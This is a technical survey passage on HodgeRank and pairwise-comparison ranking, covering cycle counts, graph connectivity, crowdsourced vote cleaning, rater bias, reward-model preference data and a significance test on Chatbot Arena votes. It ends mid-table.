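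The 2012 follow-up also tested random designs in which every video appears in the same number of pairs. These eliminated global cycles with 72 pairs instead of 84 and gave more accurate rankings when fewer than 40% of the pairs were used. Averaged over all sample sizes, the two designs were almost equally accurate, with a tau of 0.954 for both.

### Counting independent cycles

A comparison graph with m edges, n items and c separate pieces has

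m − n + c

independent cycles. To see why, connect the items in each piece with as few edges as possible, which takes n − c edges in all. These edges form trees, meaning graphs without loops. Every further edge then closes one new loop. One complete graph of 16 videos has 120 − 16 + 1 = 105 independent cycles, and the ten LIVE graphs together have 1,200 − 160 + 10 = 1,050.

A comparison graph that is a tree has no cycles, so some set of scores always fits it perfectly. For example, if 15 comparisons connect 16 videos, an analyst can set one video's score to zero and work outwards, choosing each new score to match the next margin. This works even if the raters answered at random, so a zero residual on so few comparisons is not evidence that they were consistent.

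The problem gradually shrinks as more pairs are compared. If the margins are random numbers of similar size and the pairs have equal weights, the average cyclicity ratio is (m − n + c)/m. For 16 videos, this is 25% with 20 pairs, 50% with 30 pairs and 87.5% with all 120. A measured ratio of 25% is no better than chance on the 20-pair graph, but it is good evidence of a shared ranking on the complete graph.

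The number of votes per pair also affects the cyclicity ratio, which makes one of the highest published ratios hard to interpret. In *On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos*, Jang and Lee (2016) analyzed 8,471 comparisons of 49 amateur YouTube videos by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The cyclicity ratio was 67%, so the inconsistent part of the data was about twice as large as the part explained by a ranking.

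However, each pair had received only about seven votes. Suppose the viewers' true preferences had no cycles and a typical pair split viewers 62 to 38. With seven votes per pair, sampling error alone would produce a cyclicity ratio of about 67%. With 32 votes per pair, as in the LIVE data, the same preferences would give about 32%. The 67% therefore need not reflect any cyclic preferences.

Some of the cycles may still be real, because these videos differ in content and type of defect as well as in severity. Viewers preferred a blurred slide show of landscapes to a jerky, badly focused cooking video, and the cooking video to shaky footage of soldiers on patrol, but preferred the patrol footage to the slide show. Jang and Lee point out that viewers have to weigh one defect against another, which depends on taste. The LIVE raters had an easier task, since they always compared versions of the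 same scene.

Jang and Lee found that the global part was far smaller than the local part. They concluded that people can easily rank videos of very different quality and struggle with similar ones. The small global part does not support this conclusion. If the website chose pairs at random, only about one pair in a thousand would have had no votes, and a graph that dense leaves almost no room for global cycles whatever people prefer. The margins support the conclusion better, because they grew with the difference between two videos' scores. A clustering algorithm found no clear quality levels and at most separated a small group of poor videos from the rest.

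### When global cycles disappear

Mathematicians have worked out how dense a random graph must be before global cycles disappear. In the standard Erdős–Rényi model, each pair of n items is joined by an edge with the same probability p, independently of the other pairs. At very low p, the graph consists of small trees, which have no cycles. As p rises, long cycles appear while triangles are still rare, so most cycles are global. At higher p, triangles fill in the long cycles, which are then no longer global.

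Kahle, in *Topology of random clique complexes*, proved where these changes happen as n grows. Global cycles are almost always possible when p is between n^(−1) and n^(−1/2), and almost never possible when p is below n^(−1) or above n^(−1/3). The range between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3) remained open until Kahle (2012) showed, in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes*, that the upper limit is roughly n^(−1/2). Later accounts, such as *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes* (2022), give the same two limits.

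The original HodgeRank paper cites Kahle for a different range, with global cycles only when p is between 1/n² and 1/n. This is a mistake, since the correct range begins at 1/n. Below 1/n, in the range the paper gives, a large random graph almost always consists of trees, which cannot contain cycles of any kind.

The error would matter for sparse data. An analyst who had compared 5% of the pairs among 100 items would wrongly dismiss global cycles by relying on the printed range of 0.01% to 1%. The correct range is roughly 1% to 10%. A random graph of this density has about 248 edges and 149 independent cycles but only about 20 triangles. Each triangle can account for at most one independent cycle, so about 130 of the cycles must be global. The paper's conclusion about Netflix still holds, because 99.78% of the film pairs have a margin, far above either limit.

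Xu and colleagues used the correct upper limit but credited it to Kahle's earlier paper, which had proved only the weaker one. Their simulations show that the limit is too low for small graphs. Global cycles disappeared at densities of about 0.7 for 16 items, 0.5 for 32 and 0.4 for 64, roughly three times n^(−1/2).

A short calculation explains the difference. Any edge that lies on a loop but not in a triangle makes a global cycle possible. The expected number of edges in no triangle is

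[n(n − 1)/2] · p · (1 − p²)^(n−2).

For 16 items, this is about 12 when p is 0.25, about 1 when p is 0.5, and less than 0.01 when p is 0.7. Real comparison graphs are seldom random in this sense, because some items attract far more votes than others, but analysts can check their own graph directly. Xu and colleagues did so with persistent homology, which updates the number of separate pieces and unfilled loops with each added pair.

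### Weak links and score errors

Even a connected graph with many triangles and a small residual can produce unreliable scores. Suppose there are two groups of ten items. Ten people judge every pair within each group, but only one pair, A and B, connects the groups. The graph has 91 edges and 72 independent cycles, all of them inside the groups. The edge between A and B is not on any cycle, so the regression always fits the margin between A and B exactly.

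All 100 score gaps between the groups depend on that one margin. If people in general prefer A by six to four, but the ten raters happen to prefer B by six to four, the margin changes from 0.2 to −0.2. Every gap between the groups is then wrong by 0.4, but the residual on the A-B edge is still zero. The same error on a pair within a group would change that pair's score gap by only 0.08, because the other comparisons in the group also help determine the scores.

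Algebraic connectivity measures this kind of weakness. It is the smallest positive eigenvalue of a connected graph's Laplacian matrix, and also the smallest possible value of

Σ w(i,j) · (s(i) − s(j))²

over all scores that sum to zero and whose squares sum to one. A small value means that some large change in the scores would barely alter the fitted margins, so the data cannot rule it out.

In the example, where every edge has weight 1, such a change raises the scores of one whole group and lowers those of the other. If the scores are 1/√20 in one group and −1/√20 in the other, every term in the sum is zero except the one for the link, which is 0.2. Adjusting the scores of A and B slightly lowers the sum to its minimum, 0.17. A complete graph on 20 items has an algebraic connectivity of 20.

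Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, use a standard result from linear algebra to turn this number into a limit on the error:

size of the score error ≤ size of the error in the net margins / algebraic connectivity.

Here the size of a list of errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. The mistake on the A-B edge changes the net margins of A and B by 0.4 in opposite directions, which has size 0.57. The bound on the score error is therefore 0.57/0.17, or about 3.3. The actual error is 0.89, since all 20 scores move by 0.2. On the complete graph, the same mistake would cause a score error of only 0.03. The bound describes the worst case, so low connectivity indicates that the scores may be wrong but not by how much.

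### Choosing which pairs to compare

Osting and colleagues compared the algebraic connectivity produced by three ways of choosing pairs. Random sampling with replacement can repeat a pair at any time, while random sampling without replacement uses every pair once before repeating any. Greedy sampling finds the weakest part of the current graph and adds the pair that should strengthen it most. In the two-group example, it would add another link between the groups, doubling the connectivity from 0.17 to 0.34.

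In random graphs the weak point is usually a single item with few comparisons, and not a split into two groups. Osting and colleagues show that the algebraic connectivity is close to the number of comparisons of the least-compared item, which leads to these estimates:

with replacement: np · [1 − √(2/p₀) · √(1 − 2/n)]

without replacement: np · [1 − √(2/p₀) · √(1 − p)]

Here p is the number of comparisons divided by the number of possible pairs, and p₀ is np/log n. The graph is likely to be connected only if p₀ is above 1. For 16 items and 90 comparisons, the estimates are 4.4 with replacement and 7.9 without. Sampling without replacement evens out the number of comparisons per item as the graph fills up, while sampling with replacement leaves some items with fewer comparisons by chance. The advantage shrinks as the number of items grows, and Osting and colleagues prove that the two methods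 become equivalent in the limit.

The researchers then measured the errors in the scores themselves. In 1,000 simulations with 16 items, greedy sampling was most accurate when comparisons were few. Sampling without replacement became nearly as accurate as more pairs were compared, and sampling with replacement was the least accurate throughout. The differences shrank when they reversed 10% or 30% of the answers at random. The three methods ranked the same on the LIVE votes and on a set of 43,266 comparisons of 240 images by 328 people online.

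For small studies, Osting and colleagues recommend starting with greedy sampling, then switching to random sampling without replacement. They suggest switching when the number of comparisons reaches half the number of possible pairs, which is 60 for 16 items. For very large studies, they recommend sampling with replacement, which is almost as accurate at that scale and lets separate servers hand out pairs without tracking which ones others have used. The greedy method is too slow for large graphs because it recomputes an eigenvector after every comparison.

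Greedy sampling doesn't depend on people's answers, so researchers can plan the whole sequence of pairs in advance. Other methods use the answers to decide what to ask next. *Active sampling for subjective video quality assessment* (2018) describes a design that starts with random pairs and then asks people only about the pairs that remain confusing. Tests on the LIVE videos suggested that this reduces the number of pairs needed to learn the ranking.

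Such a design makes the cyclicity ratio harder to compare between studies. It moves votes from clear pairs to near ties, where the ranking component is small and most of the margin is random error, so the ratio can rise even when people's preferences are the same.

Researchers who want to measure cycles also face a different trade-off from those who only want accurate scores. With 1,200 votes on 16 items, they could collect ten votes on each of the 120 pairs and have 105 independent cycles to examine. If they used only 30 pairs, each pair would get 40 votes, which would halve its sampling error, but there would be only 15 independent cycles.

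### Preference data split by prompt

The comparison graphs behind reward models are much more fragmented than any of these. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms at least one separate piece. A dataset with 5,000 prompts and one pair of responses for each has 10,000 items, 5,000 edges and 5,000 pieces. It therefore has 5,000 − 10,000 + 5,000 = 0 independent cycles, and its cyclicity ratio is zero whichever responses the raters chose.

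Several open datasets are close to this minimum. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses per prompt, and MultiPref averages about two pairs per prompt. Community Alignment has four responses per prompt, enough for three independent cycles, but its pick-one format leaves no inconsistency in the log-odds.

The comparisons also don't relate scores for responses to different prompts. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes none of the fitted margins, so with 5,000 prompts, 5,000 constants are undetermined. A reward model addresses this by using the same network parameters for every prompt, so training on one comparison affects its scores for other responses, including responses to other prompts.

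A reward model that shares parameters across responses can fit poorly even where the comparison graph has no cycles. Suppose the model scores each response by multiplying its length by a single weight. Raters prefer the longer of two essays by a margin of 0.6, and the shorter of two answers to a request for a phone number by the same margin. If the difference in length is the same in both pairs, the best weight is zero, and the model predicts a tie for each pair. Separate scores for the four responses would fit perfectly, so the misfit comes from the model's limited form. A network that took the prompt into account could remove it.

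*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies how such links carry information between responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model and then uses it to tune a chatbot. The paper's theory covers a single prompt and a graph of all its possible responses. Some edges are comparisons by raters, and others connect responses that a pretrained network already tends to score alike. The model estimates the gap between two responses by following paths through both kinds of edge, and the estimate becomes less certain as the variance along the path increases. As in the example with two groups, accuracy depends on how well the graph connects the items, but here pretraining supplies many of the connections.

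Qiu and colleagues apply the theory to two ways of producing the responses. Usually, the chatbot writes each one independently. In their alternative, it writes several continuations of the same opening, and further continuations of those, so the responses branch like a tree. The branches show only which text the responses share, so raters' comparisons can still form cycles. The theory predicts that branching reduces the reward model's uncertainty when the task is very diverse and comparisons are scarce. It predicts that branching increases uncertainty for diverse tasks where the connections from pretraining are very precise, and makes no difference in the remaining cases.

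They tested this on conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, with about 20,000 pairs of each type per task. They then tuned language models with the resulting reward models and compared their answers to new prompts. The language models tuned with reward models from branching data won 74% of the comparisons for conversation, 63% for mathematics and 58% for summaries, an average of 65%. In another test on conversation, the reward models picked the best of 4 to 512 responses for further training. Results kept improving with more candidates when the reward model came from branching data, but hardly changed when it came from independent responses.

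Both datasets contained the same number of pairs, so the structure of the responses can matter even when the amount of data stays the same. The experiment is weaker evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 both chose the preferred response in each training pair and judged the final answers. The branching data also did better in a comparison with ground-truth labels.

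## Telling careless raters from dissenting ones in crowdsourced comparisons

HodgeRank averages the votes on each pair before it fits any scores, so the cyclicity ratio does not measure how much the raters disagreed. A margin of 0.2 can come from ten people who split six to four or from ten who all reported the same slight preference. One needs the individual votes to tell whether a poor fit comes from careless raters, different tastes or a cycle in the average.

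### Splitting the misfit into disagreement and cycles

Suppose rater k gives items i and j the margin Yₖ(i,j), and Y(i,j) is the average over the w(i,j) raters who judged that pair. For any scores s, a rater's misfit is the sum of two differences:

Yₖ(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j)) = [Yₖ(i,j) − Y(i,j)] + [Y(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))].

Squaring both sides and adding over the raters of one pair gives the squares of the two brackets plus a cross term. The second bracket is the same for every rater, and the first adds up to zero because deviations from an average cancel, so the cross term is zero. Adding over all pairs then gives

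Σ [Yₖ(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))]² = Σ [Yₖ(i,j) − Y(i,j)]² + Σ w(i,j) · [Y(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))]².

The sums that contain Yₖ run over every vote, and the last sum runs over pairs. The first sum on the right measures rater disagreement and does not depend on the scores. HodgeRank minimises the last sum, and the minimum is the squared size of the cyclic component of the average. The total misfit of the best scores therefore equals rater disagreement plus this squared size.

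In the Condorcet profile, three voters judge three pairs. If each vote is 1 or −1, the nine squared votes add up to 9. Around the loop from A to B to C and back, each pair gets two votes of 1 and one of −1, so its average is 1/3. The squared deviations on a pair are 4/9, 4/9 and 16/9, which makes 8/3 per pair and 8 in total. The averages contribute 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1, all of it cyclic, because A, B and C have equal scores. Disagreement among the voters therefore accounts for 8 of the total of 9, the cycle for 1 and the ranking for 0. The cyclicity ratio is still 100%, because it leaves out disagreement.

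The same calculation works on real votes. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) gives the vote counts for one of the ten original videos in the LIVE tests. Thirty-two people judged each pair of the video's 16 versions, and the 3,840 votes divide as follows.

| Part | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,525 | 39.7% |
| Rater disagreement | 2,019 | 52.6% |
| Cyclic component of the average | 296 | 7.7% |

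Disagreement is nearly seven times as large as the cyclic component, even in a test of technical quality. With 32 votes per pair, sampling error alone would produce about 57 of the 296 cyclic units, and capping the margins adds more.

### Finding individual bad votes

Some of the disagreement may come from people who clicked without looking. The robust version of HodgeRank in *Robust Statistical Ranking* gives every vote its own error term:

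Yₖ(i,j) = s(i) − s(j) + eₖ(i,j) + noise.

With a free error term for each vote, the model could fit any data perfectly. The method therefore charges for errors by minimising

½ Σ [Yₖ(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j)) − eₖ(i,j)]² + λ Σ |eₖ(i,j)|.

The second sum is a LASSO penalty, which sets most of the terms to exactly zero. A vote gets a nonzero error only if it differs from the fitted score gap by more than λ.

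For any choice of errors, the best scores are the HodgeRank scores of the corrected votes, and the residual is the cyclic part of those votes. The method can therefore search for errors without estimating the scores. It looks for a few errors whose cyclic part resembles the cyclic part of the data, and the ranking component does not affect the result. Each vote is a separate edge here, so two opposite votes on the same pair form a cycle. Counted this way, the LIVE video has 3,840 − 16 + 1 = 3,825 independent cycles. Of these, 3,720 come from disagreement within pairs and 105 from the averaged margins.

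Errors that resemble score differences are undetectable. For example, if every rater marks A down by the same amount in every comparison, A just gets a lower score.

This example shows how the method finds an error that makes the comparisons inconsistent. Suppose A, B, C and D have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each pair has one vote equal to the difference between its true scores, except that someone reversed the sign of the vote for A against D.

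| Pair | True margin | Recorded margin | HodgeRank fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C over D | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A over C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B over D | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A over D | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Because of the one mistake, the ordinary ranking puts B first, A and D tied, and C last. The triangles A-B-C and B-C-D are consistent, but the margins around A-B-D and A-C-D each add up to 6. The two inconsistent triangles share the edge between A and D, so a single error there explains both. As the analyst lowers λ, the error on that edge becomes nonzero at λ = 3, while the errors on the other five edges stay at zero however small λ gets.

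The penalty also shrinks the estimated error. At λ = 0.5, the estimate is −5, but the true error is −6. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using the LASSO only to find bad votes, then deleting them and refitting the scores. In the example, this recovers the true gaps exactly.

Without C, the data would be a single triangle with a residual of 2 on every edge, and nothing would identify the bad vote. Detecting a bad vote requires enough other comparisons around each pair.

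Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes comparing 16 items, reversing a random share of the votes. The table shows the probability that the method flags a reversed vote before a correct one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Votes reversed | 1,000 votes | 5,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 25% | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

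These errors were independent of one another, which is the easiest case. Real data are also harder because nobody knows how many votes are bad. The usual way to choose λ is to hold back some votes and predict them, but holding back a vote removes all information about its own error. Xu and colleagues instead deleted a fixed 5% of the votes. On the LIVE video, the deleted votes mostly preferred a low-ranked version to a high-ranked one, and removing them changed the order of only the tenth and eleventh versions.

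*Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) presents a faster method that gives each vote a weight of 0 or 1. It fits the scores, drops the votes that fit worst, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It ran up to 190 times faster than the LASSO with similar results, and one variant estimates the number of bad votes automatically.

A flagged comparison can be accurate. Xu and colleagues also ranked basketball teams from the 1,230 games of the 2010–11 NBA season, using the points difference as the margin. One of the thirteen games the method flagged was the Milwaukee Bucks' 98–79 win over the much stronger Los Angeles Lakers. Another four were heavy losses for the Atlanta Hawks, and deleting the flagged games moved the Hawks up from 18th place to 15th.

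### Comparisons with majority voting

Many researchers clean crowdsourced data more simply, by collecting five to ten votes on each pair and keeping only the majority answer. Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015) compared this with a method they call unified robust learning to rank (URLR) in *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels*. URLR uses the same error terms and penalty as robust HodgeRank, but it computes each image's score from its measured features, so it can also score new images.

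The features also help find errors. With m comparisons of n images, fitting a separate score for each image leaves m − n + 1 independent checks on the data, while fitting d feature weights leaves m − d. For 300 photos, 600 comparisons and 55 features, using the features raises the number of checks from 301 to 545.

Fu and colleagues argue that majority voting can create a cycle that a global method would avoid. In their example, five images have the true order E, D, C, B, A, and three people judge each of five pairs. Two of the three are right about each neighboring pair, but two of the three wrongly put A above E, so the majority answers form a loop. The mistake cannot be found from the votes alone, because every pair has the same two-to-one majority and reversing any one would break the loop. Finding it would require the image features or comparisons of more pairs.

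The experiments covered five datasets. The table compares URLR with majority voting and with no cleaning at all.

| Property | Data | Comparisons removed by URLR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting photos | 2,222 photos, 16,000 comparisons | 20% | URLR best; majority voting about level with no cleaning |
| Interesting video advertisements | 420 videos, 60,000 comparisons | 20% | URLR best, by less |
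| Attributes of celebrity faces | 772 photos, five votes per pair | 7%, or 27% with random votes added | URLR best; majority voting beat no cleaning only with random votes added |
| Attributes of scenes | 2,688 photos, five votes per pair | 7%, or 27% with random votes added | URLR best; majority voting no better than no cleaning |
| Age of faces | 1,002 photos, simulated errors | Varied | URLR best when errors were common |

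A version of robust HodgeRank that did not use the features to find errors usually came second. It did nearly as well as URLR on the advertisements, where 10 to 15 people had compared all the videos in a category, so there were plenty of votes to check against one another.

Only the age test has right answers that don't depend on opinion. Fu and colleagues measured how often 20 careful people misjudged which of two faces was older, then introduced errors into 10% of the comparisons following the same pattern. Adding random answers raised the error rate to about 25%. At 10%, both global methods did almost as well as a model trained on the true ages. At 25%, URLR was clearly better than the version without features, and its accuracy peaked when it removed about a quarter of the comparisons. Majority voting helped when each pair had five votes, but URLR was more accurate once it removed more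 than 10% of the comparisons.

URLR can also reject good votes when its features don't capture something that people notice. It flagged a vote that a photo of a woman on a bench was more interesting than one of a beach, although the vote matched the reference ranking. Fu and colleagues suggest that the features could not describe the woman's odd facial appearance. *Deep Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction in Crowdsourcing* (2019) replaces the fixed features with ones that a neural network learns, and reports better detection and rankings.

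### Raters who favor one side of the screen

Treating every bad vote as a separate accident ignores the fact that careless votes often come from the same people. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, look for people who tend to click on one side of the screen. They give each rater a bias term bₖ:

Yₖ(i,j) = s(i) − s(j) + bₖ + noise,

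where i is the item on the left. If the website places items at random, a careful person with unusual tastes will still choose the left item about half the time. A strong preference for one side is therefore evidence of carelessness and not of dissent.

With hundreds of raters, some will favor one side by chance. To limit these false alarms, the method pairs each rater's bias term with a decoy, an artificial variable that has the same correlations but no connection to the answers. It gradually relaxes a LASSO penalty and records which of the two becomes nonzero first. The number of decoys that come first estimates how many bias terms come first by chance, and the method uses this estimate to set a cutoff that keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged raters at about 10%. In simulations with 50 biased raters among 150, it found 48 to 50 of them on average, and 10% to 13% of the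 raters it flagged were unbiased.

| Task | Raters | Comparisons | Raters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face is older (30 photos) | 94 | 14,011 | 17 |
| Which text is harder to read (490 texts) | 346 | 8,000 | 6 |
| Which image looks better (240 images) | 342 | 52,043 | 20, for one of 15 original images |
| Which college is more attractive (261 colleges) | 340 | 8,823 | 36 |

Some raters obviously favor one side. In the face task, one person clicked left all 40 times, and another clicked right 270 times out of 360. In the image task, everyone who always chose the same side chose the left, and Xu and colleagues found that the website had selected the left button by default. Correcting for the side biases in the face task brought the order of several closely ranked faces closer to their true age order.

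The evidence in other cases is weak. Three of the 36 people flagged in the college task had given only one, two and three answers respectively, which is too few to establish a habit.

The method also doesn't fully separate carelessness from dissent. Two people in the reading task each clicked left all six times. The method flagged the one whose answers matched the overall ranking three times and cleared the one whose answers matched it five times. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage over just counting clicks. But one careful person in 32 would click the same side all six times by chance, whatever their opinions, and the method is more likely to flag such a person if their opinions are unusual.

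### Raters with their own scores

Mixed-effects HodgeRank models dissent directly. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, keep the bias term and let a rater's scores differ from the common ones:

Yₖ(i,j) = [s(i) + dₖ(i)] − [s(j) + dₖ(j)] + bₖ + noise.

Here dₖ(i) is the amount by which rater k's score for item i differs from the common score. The penalty treats all of a rater's deviations as a group, so a rater either follows the common scores exactly or gets a full set of personal ones. The method starts from ordinary HodgeRank and gradually relaxes the penalty, so that raters get personal scores one after another, starting with those who differ most and have given many answers. Predictions of held-out votes determine when to stop.

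In the Condorcet profile, each voter could have scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3 in their own order of preference. These personal scores account for all eight units of disagreement. The remaining unit arises because scores cannot exactly fit a ranking of three items when margins cannot exceed 1. If each voter's first choice beat their last by 2, personal scores would fit every vote, and the three voters' margins would average zero on every pair, leaving no cycle.

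Xu and colleagues trained the model on 70% of the votes and predicted the other 30%, repeating this 20 times. The table gives the mean squared error. In the three real datasets, where every vote is 1 or −1, predicting a tie for every pair would give an error of 1.

| Data | HodgeRank | Mixed-effects HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Age of faces | 0.572 | 0.446 |
| Image quality, one original | 0.514 | 0.324 |
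| Colleges | 0.822 | 0.720 |

The new model predicted better on every dataset, but the table does not show how much of the gain came from personal tastes and how much from the bias terms. In the image task, nine of the first ten people to gain personal scores had clicked on the same side almost every time. Their personal scores were all close to zero, as they would be if these people were indifferent to the images. In the college task, only seven of the 340 people gained personal scores. The average person had given 26 answers about 261 colleges, too few to distinguish an unusual taste from noise.

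*From Social to Individuals* (2018) reduces this problem by modeling a rater's deviation as different weights on the items' features, so a few answers about some items help estimate the rater's scores for others. It also provides a Bradley-Terry version of the model.

### Locating the sources that disagree

Once an analyst has averaged the votes, HodgeRank can show which pairs of items are inconsistent but not which raters conflict. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) instead builds a graph whose nodes are the sources of the rankings, such as raters or search engines. An edge joins two sources that have ranked some of the same items. The method uses a sheaf, a mathematical structure for checking whether pieces of data agree where they overlap. An edge counts as obstructed if its two sources order any of their shared items differently.

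Suppose source 1 ranks A > B > C, source 2 ranks B > C > D, and source 3 ranks C > D > A. Sources 1 and 2 agree on the order of B and C, and sources 2 and 3 agree on the order of C and D, but sources 1 and 3 disagree on the order of A and C. The method reports only the edge between A and C. In the averaged flow, that edge has a margin of zero, which could also mean that everyone was indifferent.

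Agreement between every two sources does not guarantee a common ranking. If one source has compared only A with B, another only B with C, and a third only C with A, no two of them have compared the same pair, so no edge is obstructed. Their answers can still form a cycle. HodgeRank would detect it, since the cyclicity ratio is 100%. Sargsyan detects it in a second step, which merges the sources, draws an arrow for every preference, and checks for a loop. If there is none, a common ranking exists.

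The method counts even a slight difference in order as a conflict and doesn't indicate which source is at fault. Two random rankings of three items differ five times out of six. In a simulated committee of 50 people with diverse preferences over eight options, 174 of the 179 edges were obstructed. The method is therefore most useful for combining sources that ought to agree, and Sargsyan presents it for that purpose.

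### When the outliers are a minority

The methods that delete votes rely on bad votes being rare and fitting the ranking poorly, but the votes of an honest minority can also be rare and fit poorly. Suppose 80 people rank four items A, B, C, D and 20 people rank them D, C, B, A. The HodgeRank scores are 0.45, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.45, so a vote for A over D (+1) misses the fitted gap of 0.9 by 0.1, while a vote for D over A (−1) misses it by 1.9. Deleting the worst-fitting 5% of the 600 votes removes every vote for D over A and ten other minority votes. Deleting 20% removes the whole minority and leaves a unanimous dataset. The cyclicity ratio is 1/6 before and after the 20% deletion, so it can't be used to detect the loss.

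Fu and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of asking raters whether the Monkey King of Chinese legend or the Cookie Monster of *Sesame Street* is more interesting. If most raters grew up with *Sesame Street*, the vote of someone who knows the Chinese story better is "an outlier under the consensus". They defend the model by saying it is meant to learn what most people would agree on, and they concede that its scores could be meaningless for someone with completely different tastes. This defense is convincing when the question has a right answer, as with ages, but weaker for interestingness or the attractiveness of a college.

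Robust ranking can side with the minority on a pair. In a set of image comparisons by 186 people, Xu and colleagues found that seven people preferred an image with blocky distortion in the background to a blurred one, and four preferred the blurred one. After removing outliers elsewhere in the data, the method ranked the blurred image higher. When 20 more people judged the pair carefully in a laboratory, 80% preferred the blurred image. This is only one pair, though, and the method sided with the four voters because their choice fitted the majority's answers to other questions, so it would not side with a group that disagreed with the majority throughout.

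Mixed-effects HodgeRank protects dissenters better because it can give them their own scores without deleting their votes. In the face task, the common ranking put a 46-year-old above a 51-year-old, but one person whose ranking differed considerably from it had the two in the right order. Another person's ranking was nearly the reverse of the common one, and Xu and colleagues call this person adversarial and recommend removal. Removal is justified here because the faces have true ages, so the person was either wrong or had misread the question. In a survey of tastes, the same answers could reflect a sincere opposite preference, and the model would give the same result in either case.

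A rater's own consistency is evidence that does not depend on the majority. Xu and colleagues describe an older check, the transitivity satisfaction rate, which is the share of a rater's triangles that contain no cycle. Someone who answers at random would average about 75%, while each of the 20 dissenters in the example would score 100%. The check requires raters to judge every pair. It would also give a perfect score to someone who misread the question and reversed every answer.

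## Testing whether Chatbot Arena votes support a ranking

HodgeRank produces a ranking from any connected comparison graph, even if every vote is random. A high ranking share (one minus the cyclicity ratio) doesn't prove that the votes support the ranking, because random votes on a sparse graph can also produce a high share. To interpret a share, an analyst has to compare it with the shares that random votes would produce on the same graph. Luo and Liu proposed a test based on this comparison, called SigRank, and applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena.

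### Flipping the signs

SigRank starts with the ranking share of the observed margins. It then reverses each margin with probability one half and recomputes the share, keeping the graph, the weights and the sizes of the margins the same. Many repetitions show how high the share gets when the directions are random. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random flows with at least the observed share) / (1 + number of random flows).

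The test's null hypothesis is that the sign of each margin is an independent fair coin flip, whatever the size of the margin. A small p-value means that the observed signs fit a set of scores better than random signs usually do. The test doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula linking scores to votes.

The average share under random signs has a simple formula. The squared size of the ranking component is a sum of terms, one for each combination of two edges, and each term contains the product of those edges' signs. For two different edges, this product is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the term averages zero. Only the terms that combine an edge with itself remain, which gives

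expected share = Σ h(e) · v(e) / Σ v(e).

Here v(e) is the energy of edge e, its weight times its squared margin. The leverage h(e) is how far the fitted score gap on the edge moves when the edge's own margin rises by 1. In the earlier example of two groups of ten items joined by one pair, the leverage is 1 for the joining pair and 0.2 for each of the 90 pairs inside the groups. The leverages on any connected graph with n items add up to n − 1, which is 19 in this example, so if all m edges have the same energy, the expected share is (n − 1)/m. If most of the energy is on edges with high leverage, the share can be much higher.

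Luo and Liu illustrate the test with five items, A to E. Two people judge each of eight pairs and always agree, and nobody compares B with A or C. In the first example, every vote follows the order A, B, C, D, E. The second example reverses the votes on five of the eight pairs.

| | Votes follow one order | Five pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | A over C, D and E; B over D and E; C over D and E; D over E | C over A and D; D over A and B; A over E; B over E; E over C and D |
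| Scores of A, B, C, D, E | 0.65, 0.40, 0.15, −0.40, −0.80 | −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Ranking share | 86.25% | 6.25% |
| Expected share | 25% | 25% |
| Sign patterns with at least this share | 28 of 65,536 | 59,116 of 65,536 |
| p-value | 0.0004 | 0.90 |

Each of the 16 votes is a separate edge, so the expected share is 4/16 and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sign patterns. The regression returns scores in both examples, but only the scores from the first are evidence of a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, has finite scores only for the second example. It has none for the first because A won all its comparisons, so raising A's score always improves the fit.

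The result depends on treating the two votes on a pair as independent. Combining them into one margin per pair leaves eight edges and only 256 sign patterns. The same 28 patterns reach 86.25%, so the p-value rises to 28/256, or 0.11. No other sign pattern gives a higher share on this graph, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold with eight edges.

Three consistent votes on a triangle are only weak evidence of a ranking, because random votes are consistent with some order three times out of four. Luo and Liu join eleven triangles at one shared item. Random votes would make all eleven consistent with probability (3/4)¹¹, or about 4%, so the combined test detects a ranking that no single triangle could establish.

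Careless votes weaken the evidence by shrinking the gap between the observed and expected shares. If each sign is wrong with probability ε, the gap is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)² on average. With 10% of the signs wrong, the share in the first example would fall from 86% to about 64%.

### Two groups of chatbots

The Chatbot Arena data contain 22,998 votes on 20 models in 20 languages. Luo and Liu use one edge for each pair of models in each language, weighted by the number of votes, and fit one set of scores to all the languages. Two models compared in nine languages therefore have nine parallel edges, and a disagreement between two languages counts as a cycle.

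The 24 tests covered the individual languages and four groups of related models. After correction for multiple testing, 13 of them detected a ranking. The results for two of the groups show what the test adds to an ordinary Bradley-Terry analysis.

| | LLaMA group | Pythia group |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 2 |
| Votes | 2,684 | 164 |
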